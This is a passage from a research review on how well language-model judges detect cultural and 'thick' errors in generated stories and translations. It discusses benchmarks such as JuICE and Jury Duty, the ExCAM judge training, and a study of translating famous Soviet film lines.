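Flagging the soda is clearly right if the story makes a claim about the group, such as that fans in Seoul always drink soda. It is also reasonable if the soda contradicts something else in the story, such as the character having just ordered beer. If the only complaint is that few fans would drink soda, flagging it enforces a stereotype.

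It takes many stories to tell whether a model gives characters sodas at a realistic rate. Suppose 15 of every 100 people in such a bar have a soft drink. A model that gives sodas to 15 of 100 characters represents the bar well, but a judge that flags every soda would report 15 errors, and training on its verdicts would remove non-drinkers from the model's stories. A model that gives sodas to 90 of 100 characters has a real fault. In a single story, a soda should count as a minor error at most. The readers in *JuICE* could rate an error as minor, but the F1 score counts it the same as a serious one.

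Giving a reason for the soda would help, but only to a point. If every non-drinker needs an excuse, the stories imply that normal Koreans drink. Drawing attention to an exception can also cause offence. The benchmark includes an objection to one story's remark that a Black factory worker does not seem "the obvious choice for a tutor", while the football story was faulted for not remarking on an unusual character.

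Automated judges can help detect explicit generalisations. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) used a Llama model to detect answers that attribute a trait to a whole group. When the model flagged a generalisation, two human checkers each agreed 71% of the time, and when it flagged none, they agreed at least 98% of the time. This method can't help with the soda example, because the story makes no statement about Koreans in general.

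### When two groups disagree about the same picture

A judge may also have to choose between cultures. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China see it as fresh and reliable. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) collects 626 such cases, each with a generated image of food, clothing or architecture and an opinion question answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The images come in matched pairs, one American and one Chinese, such as two versions of a celebratory meal.

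Five American and five Chinese annotators, all aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures, rated the images. Agreement within each group was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the two groups' average ratings correlated at −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups recognised which culture an image showed, so they disagreed about its merits. The team deliberately wrote questions that might divide the groups, so this doesn't show how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general.

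Six models, three from American companies and three from Chinese ones, then judged every item under ten prompts. The prompts were in English or Chinese, and most told the model to answer as an American or a Chinese person. The table shows how many points the models' ratings were from each group's.

| Images | Distance from American annotators | Distance from Chinese annotators |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
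| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The judges seem to side with the Chinese annotators on Chinese images, but much of this agreement comes from leniency. They rarely gave a 1 or 2, even to the 213 images that the American annotators rated that low. The Chinese annotators gave the higher scores on most of the disputed images, so a lenient judge agrees with them by default. On a set of images that the Americans rated higher, the same judges might have seemed to side with the Americans.

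Lee and colleagues argue that leniency isn't the whole explanation, because most judges' ratings of Chinese images were still closer to the Chinese annotators' when the judges were told to answer as an American. But even the most effective American persona gave low ratings to only 22% to 27% of the images that Americans had rated low, so the judges were still quite lenient. Every model's ratings also correlated more strongly with the Chinese annotators' ratings, which is better evidence for the argument because uniform leniency wouldn't produce that difference. However, the judges rated American images 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones on average. The American annotators also preferred the American images, by 2.20 points, while the Chinese annotators preferred the Chinese ones by 0.85. It is therefore unclear whether the judges' ratings reflect anything like a Chinese point of view.

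Changing the prompt's language or making the persona more detailed made almost no difference. The persona's nationality mattered more. The judges' ratings differed from those of annotators from the image's own culture by 0.81 points when the persona matched that culture and by 1.09 when it didn't. Showing the judges five rated examples backfired. On Chinese images, their ratings moved further from the Americans', even when Americans had rated the examples.

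Personas are also a doubtful substitute for a varied panel of readers. Pothugunta and Lalor had ten models answer the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, as people from ten countries. In 10 of 12 subject areas, the models' answers for the five more ethnically diverse countries followed a single pattern more closely than people's did. Part of this difference comes from the method, because each model answered under six similar prompts and was counted as six respondents. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* gave each country four personas, and any two of them took the same side of a dilemma about 94% to 95% of the time on average. Those personas came from small, older models, and the check included no human panel for comparison. Still, a developer who used them to look for disagreement within a country would find little.

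Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group of people separately. The *JuICE* data would allow a rough breakdown by gender for the Indonesian readers, six men and four women. For Bangladesh, the team would have to recruit more women first.

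## What makes judges better at finding thick errors

Native readers disagree about some errors, but judges also miss many that readers agree on. Researchers have tried several fixes, which differ mainly in how much human cultural knowledge they give the judge. A prompt that describes thick errors provides very little. Training on cultural datasets adds some of what the annotators knew, and an expert's notes on a passage can provide nearly everything a judge needs to assess it.

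### Describing thick errors in the prompt

The basic prompt in *JuICE* asks for cultural and linguistic errors without defining them. *JuICE* also tested whether Gemma 4 31B would do better with definitions of the seven error categories, annotated example paragraphs, or both. The examples were 16 paragraphs, two for each category with all their known errors listed and two without errors. In another version, the 14 faulty paragraphs contained only thin errors, to test whether any examples would help equally.

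| Added to the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.598 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Examples of thin errors only | 0.580 | 0.339 | 0.426 |
| Definitions | 0.549 | 0.367 | 0.438 |
| Examples from all seven categories | 0.521 | 0.379 | 0.435 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.441 |

Definitions and examples together gave the highest recall, which rose by 6.8 points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones, but F1 rose by only 0.01. The team ran each condition with four versions of the prompt, and the standard deviation between versions was about 0.02, so the F1 gain may be noise.

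With definitions and examples in the prompt, Gemma may have recognised errors it had missed before, or it may have lowered its threshold and flagged more doubtful passages. The flag counts suggest it was mainly the second. For every 100 known errors, the basic prompt produced about 57 flags, 34 of which matched a known error. The prompt with definitions and examples produced about 74, of which 38 or 39 matched. Only about a quarter of the extra flags matched, compared with 60% of the original ones.

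A lower threshold can't be the whole explanation, because it should raise recall for every kind of error. Giving judges examples of only thin errors lowered recall in four of the five thick categories, so the choice of examples affects which errors a judge reports. The team also tried the guided prompts on two Gemini judges. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall rose by 12.2 points for thick cultural errors and by 9.6 for cultural inaccuracies, but fell by 1.7 for explicit linguistic errors. The prompts therefore seem to have redirected Gemini 3.1 Pro from language to culture more than from thin errors to thick ones. Its F1 fell by 0.009 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 0.016, though these figures come from a single trial of each prompt.

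The team could settle the question by comparing guided and unguided judges that raise the same number of flags, as suggested earlier for cautious judges. Some of the extra flags may be real errors missing from the list.

The gains also varied by country. With definitions and examples, Gemma's recall rose by 6 to 8 points for English answers about the three Asian countries and by 3 to 4 points for answers in the local languages. For American answers, it rose by only half a point, even though half of the errors there are thick. The team points out that a prompt can only draw out knowledge a model already has. That probably doesn't explain the American result, since Gemma must have learned a great deal about the United States. American readers agreed with each other least, so some of the errors they listed may be hard for anyone to predict.

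Choosing a stronger model helped much more than rewriting the prompt. Without any guidance, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of 0.55 and a precision of 0.46.

### Training a judge on cultural errors

Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ExCAM*, trained a judge to find cultural errors. They took material from nine datasets, including *BLEnD*, *CulturalBench* and *CaLMQA*, and rewrote each item as an instruction and a response. They assumed the responses presented as correct contained no errors, which gave them 18,800 clean examples.

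They then created faulty examples in two ways. For 12,200 examples, they used a wrong answer from the original dataset, such as Christmas being the most important family holiday in China. For another 8,300, a Qwen model inserted a mistake into a response, such as the claim that Bangla and Urdu hardly differed until the 14th century.

Leiter and colleagues used about two thirds of this material to fine-tune two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Phi-3 medium. The resulting judge, also called ExCAM, reports each error's span, type and severity, with an explanation. An answer loses five points for a major error and one for a minor error.

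The Gemma version was right about 80% of the time when deciding whether an example contained an error, compared with about 66% for the same model without the training and 50% for guessing. On a smaller test, it was also more accurate than GPT-5 on most of the datasets. GPT-5 did better on the examples from *CaLMQA*, whose long answers most resemble those in *JuICE*.

Some of ExCAM's advantage may come from having seen each dataset's format and typical wrong answers. To check this, Leiter and colleagues repeated the training nine times, each time leaving out a different dataset and testing on it. ExCAM still clearly outperformed every model without this training on four of the nine datasets. On a dataset about recognising irony, it did no better than chance.

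Many of the training errors don't resemble thick errors. Choosing Christmas as the main family holiday in China is a thin error, because anyone can look up the right answer. Other examples come from opinion surveys. In one, the task is to give the typical answer in Malaysia. The most common response was "Not too well", so "Not well at all" is labeled a major error. The label is defensible because the question is about what is typical. But a judge trained on many such examples may learn to treat minority opinions as mistakes, much as a judge might object to every Korean who orders a soda. Leiter and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overvalue the most common opinion.

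The mistakes Qwen inserted are closer to thick errors, because some occur in longer texts and involve faults such as stereotyping. Three annotators checked 80 English examples and all agreed that 94% contained a cultural error. But Qwen inserted these errors on purpose, so they had to be ones it could recognise. The *JuICE* answers were meant to be free of mistakes, so many of their errors were probably ones that the models writing them could not recognise. Even so, the Gemma version of ExCAM detected only 67% of the inserted errors that the annotators had confirmed.

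A small share of the clean examples are doubtful too, because they are answers that models wrote for *CaLMQA*, and native speakers had rated such answers poorly on culturally specific questions. If one of them contains a thick error, ExCAM learns to accept it.

Leiter and colleagues did not test ExCAM on errors that native readers had found in ordinary answers. They expect the training to teach a model how to judge, and perhaps to use knowledge it already has, but not to supply missing knowledge. In *JuICE*, extra training on regional text gave the regional models no visible advantage as judges. Practice at judging may therefore matter more than additional text about a culture, but only a test of ExCAM on errors found by native readers would show whether such practice helps with thick errors.

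### Giving the judge a human analysis

A judge's task is much easier when an expert explains what matters in a passage. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* tested this with translations of five Soviet comedies. Russian speakers still quote lines from these films in conversation, and an accurate translation can lose what makes a line worth quoting.

The researchers took the lines from polls run several years earlier by a blogger, who had asked readers to name their favourite lines from each film without suggesting any. Between 264 and 530 people took part in each poll. They kept the lines that received more than a set share of the votes, between 2% and 5% depending on the film, which left 71 lines.

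For each line, a language model drafted an analysis and a translation, and a human expert corrected both until they were acceptable. One line comes from a tsar's banquet where there are heaps of real caviar, but the rare delicacy from overseas is "eggplant caviar", a cheap Soviet canned spread. According to the approved analysis, an English translation should avoid the word "caviar" because viewers would think the spread was real caviar.

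GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 translated each film into English under six conditions. In one, they received no help. In the others, they received descriptions of the characters, the list of lines, the list with the analyses, or the approved translations, or they searched the web for the film's famous lines themselves. A human evaluator then marked major and minor errors in the 71 lines, and so did several judges. The study gives a major error five times the weight of a minor one and reports scores in units of one major error:

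score = (major errors + minor errors / 5) / number of lines

For example, an 11-line translation with four major and two minor errors scores 4.4 / 11 = 0.40. Lower scores are better.

To compare a judge with the human evaluator, the researchers ranked the six conditions by score and calculated the rank correlation for each film. The table gives averages over the five films. Its last two columns leave out the condition in which the translators received the approved translations. The judges had those translations as references, so they could easily recognise them as good.

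| Judge and what it received | GPT-6 Sol, all conditions | Opus 5.5, all conditions | GPT-6 Sol, one condition left out | Opus 5.5, one condition left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, whole text | −0.21 | −0.32 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, each line with its analysis and approved translation | +0.80 | +0.73 | +0.67 | +0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, the same | +0.72 | +0.73 | +0.53 | +0.53 |
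| GPT-5-mini, the same | +0.59 | +0.59 | +0.28 | +0.28 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge in the first two rows, so a difference between models can't explain the improvement. The negative correlations are small enough to be due to chance, so Sonnet's scores for the whole text had no clear relation to the human ranking. With the analyses and approved translations, its ranking was much closer to the human one, even without the easiest condition.

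The whole-text judge was at a disadvantage because it scored entire films, while the human evaluator scored only the famous lines. In an earlier round with GPT-5.2's translations and GPT-5.4 as the judge, only 14% of the 1,928 problems the judge flagged concerned those lines. The researchers did not test a language-model judge that received the lines without the analyses, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the analyses and how much from being directed to the lines.

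Some evidence suggests that pointing a judge to the relevant lines isn't enough. The researchers also used three older scoring models trained to estimate translation quality. Even when these models scored only the famous lines, their rankings didn't match the human one, because they gave literal translations higher scores. But a language-model judge can follow instructions, which these models can't, so it might do better with the lines alone.

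Ranking conditions is also easier than judging a single line, because averaging over many lines cancels out some of the judge's mistakes. On individual lines, Sonnet's scores correlated at only 0.44 with the human evaluator's for each translator. A developer could rely on Sonnet to compare translation methods, but it would still misjudge many individual jokes.

### What the judge missed despite the analysis

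In one film, a drunk lecturer talks about two stars, three stars and four stars, and concludes that five are best. Russian viewers recognise these as grades of Soviet cognac. The approved translation includes a note about the cognac, but Sonnet seldom penalised translations that lost the allusion, and GPT-5-mini never did. Haiku sometimes noticed the loss. GPT-5-mini also overlooked the lost rhyme in a lottery slogan.

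Sonnet was also inconsistent about substitutions. In another film, a character mockingly calls a man with a bandaged eye Kutuzov, after a Russian commander who was blind in one eye. Opus replaced Kutuzov with Nelson, which works better for English-speaking viewers. Sonnet accepted the change in its comments, but when two translations differed only in the name, it marked a major error only in the one with Nelson. Its explanations therefore don't reliably reflect how it scores.

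A judge can also give a translation too much credit for following the analysis. For one film, Sonnet scored GPT-5.2's translations higher when GPT-5.2 had received the analyses than in any other condition except the one with the approved translations. The human evaluator gave the translations made with the analyses the lowest scores. In one line, GPT-5.2 had turned a sarcastic remark about a man's cooking into a direct insult.

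All the human scores for English came from one person, the paper's first author, who had also approved the analyses and reference translations. The results therefore show that a judge can apply one expert's interpretation fairly well, but not that other Russian speakers would share it or that English-speaking viewers would find the approved jokes funny. The agreement isn't purely circular, because the evaluator didn't know which condition had produced each translation and did not always prefer those that followed the analysis. But for the current translators, the evaluator scored only one translation per condition, so small differences are unreliable.

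### Can models find and explain the passages themselves?

If models could write such analyses without help, developers would not need an expert. In the web-search condition, each translator made its own list of a film's famous lines and explained them. Sonnet then checked the lists and explanations against the approved ones. These are the totals for the five films.

| Translator | Lines found, out of 71 | Lines explained correctly |
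|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 47 |

The newer models did much better, but Opus still failed to find or correctly explain about a third of the lines. Web search may have been important. Using the text alone, GPT-5-mini rated how difficult each subtitle would be to translate, and its ratings identified the famous lines little better than chance. Most of the lines are short and use ordinary words, so nothing in the text marks them as special. Finding the tea stall problem in a new story would probably be harder, because nobody has posted a list of that story's mistakes online.

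An analysis written by a model can still be useful. For all five films, the human evaluator preferred the translations Opus produced after its own search to those it produced unaided, although Sonnet's scores improved little. The researchers did not give these analyses to a judge, so it is unclear whether they would help one find errors.

Models have improved most at using an analysis that someone else provides. Without the warning about "caviar", all three translators used the word every time. With the warning, GPT-5.2 still used it in 11 of 14 translations, while GPT-6 Sol and Opus avoided it every time. The study concludes that a translator should spend time finding and explaining the difficult passages. The same division of work would make sense for judging.

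### The cost of native readers

The analyses and reference translations took each annotator less than a day per film. The researchers could reuse them for 781 English translations and about 1,560 automatic evaluations because a film's script doesn't change. But nobody knows in advance which sentences in a new story will need explaining. A developer could instead ask native readers for notes on each request in a test set, such as what people usually eat and drink at a football match in Seoul. The judge could use these notes to list questions before checking a story.

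Marking the answers themselves is much more expensive. For *JuICE*, native readers marked the answers, checked each other's flags, and gave about 17,000 verdicts on the helper models' flags. *JuICE* gives no total cost, but reports that pay was above both each country's minimum wage and Prolific's recommended rate.

Many researchers avoid this expense. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* surveyed 33 papers. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. In eight, they did not check the judge at all, and three of those eight used judges for languages with few digital resources, such as Nepali and Yoruba. Another team built a judge for dialogues in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where the check was least needed.

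The survey recommends that researchers who use judges across languages do the following:

- compare the judge with people in every language, at least on a small sample, and report the statistical uncertainty
- describe the human evaluators' language skills, expertise, selection and pay, and allow for disagreement between them
- report results from more than one judge
- use other measures alongside the judge, or instead of it where they work as well
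- consider cultural competence separately from competence in the language

Using more than one judge will help less than it seems to, because leading judges share many of their errors. Reporting uncertainty would help more, and *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* includes a formula for it. A score varies because a model translates differently each time and because a judge scores the same translation differently each time. With T translations per condition and E evaluations of each, the smallest difference between two conditions that the researchers can distinguish from noise is about:

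1.96 × √(2 × (σₜ² / T + σₑ² / (T × E)))

Here σₜ is the standard deviation between translations and σₑ the standard deviation between evaluations. For GPT-6 Sol, these were 0.076 and 0.085. With three translations and two evaluations of each, a difference smaller than about 0.16 could be noise. Ten translations would lower this threshold to about 0.08. More runs don't correct consistent mistakes, such as a judge always overlooking the cognac.

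A researcher could follow all the survey's recommendations and still not notice that a judge misses thick errors. A single agreement figure for Bengali, for example, could be high because the judge finds most grammar mistakes. For cultural evaluation, researchers should also report recall separately for thin and thick errors, and for missing context if they have enough cases.

This would not need a benchmark as large as *JuICE*. If a judge finds about 30% of thick errors, a sample of 80 such errors would measure its recall to within about ten percentage points. The *JuICE* answers contain nearly three thick errors each, so about 30 answers per culture could be enough. In practice, a developer would need more, because errors in the same answer are not independent and readers working without helper models would find fewer errors. Measuring recall for missing context alone would take still more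 answers, since only some thick errors are of that kind.
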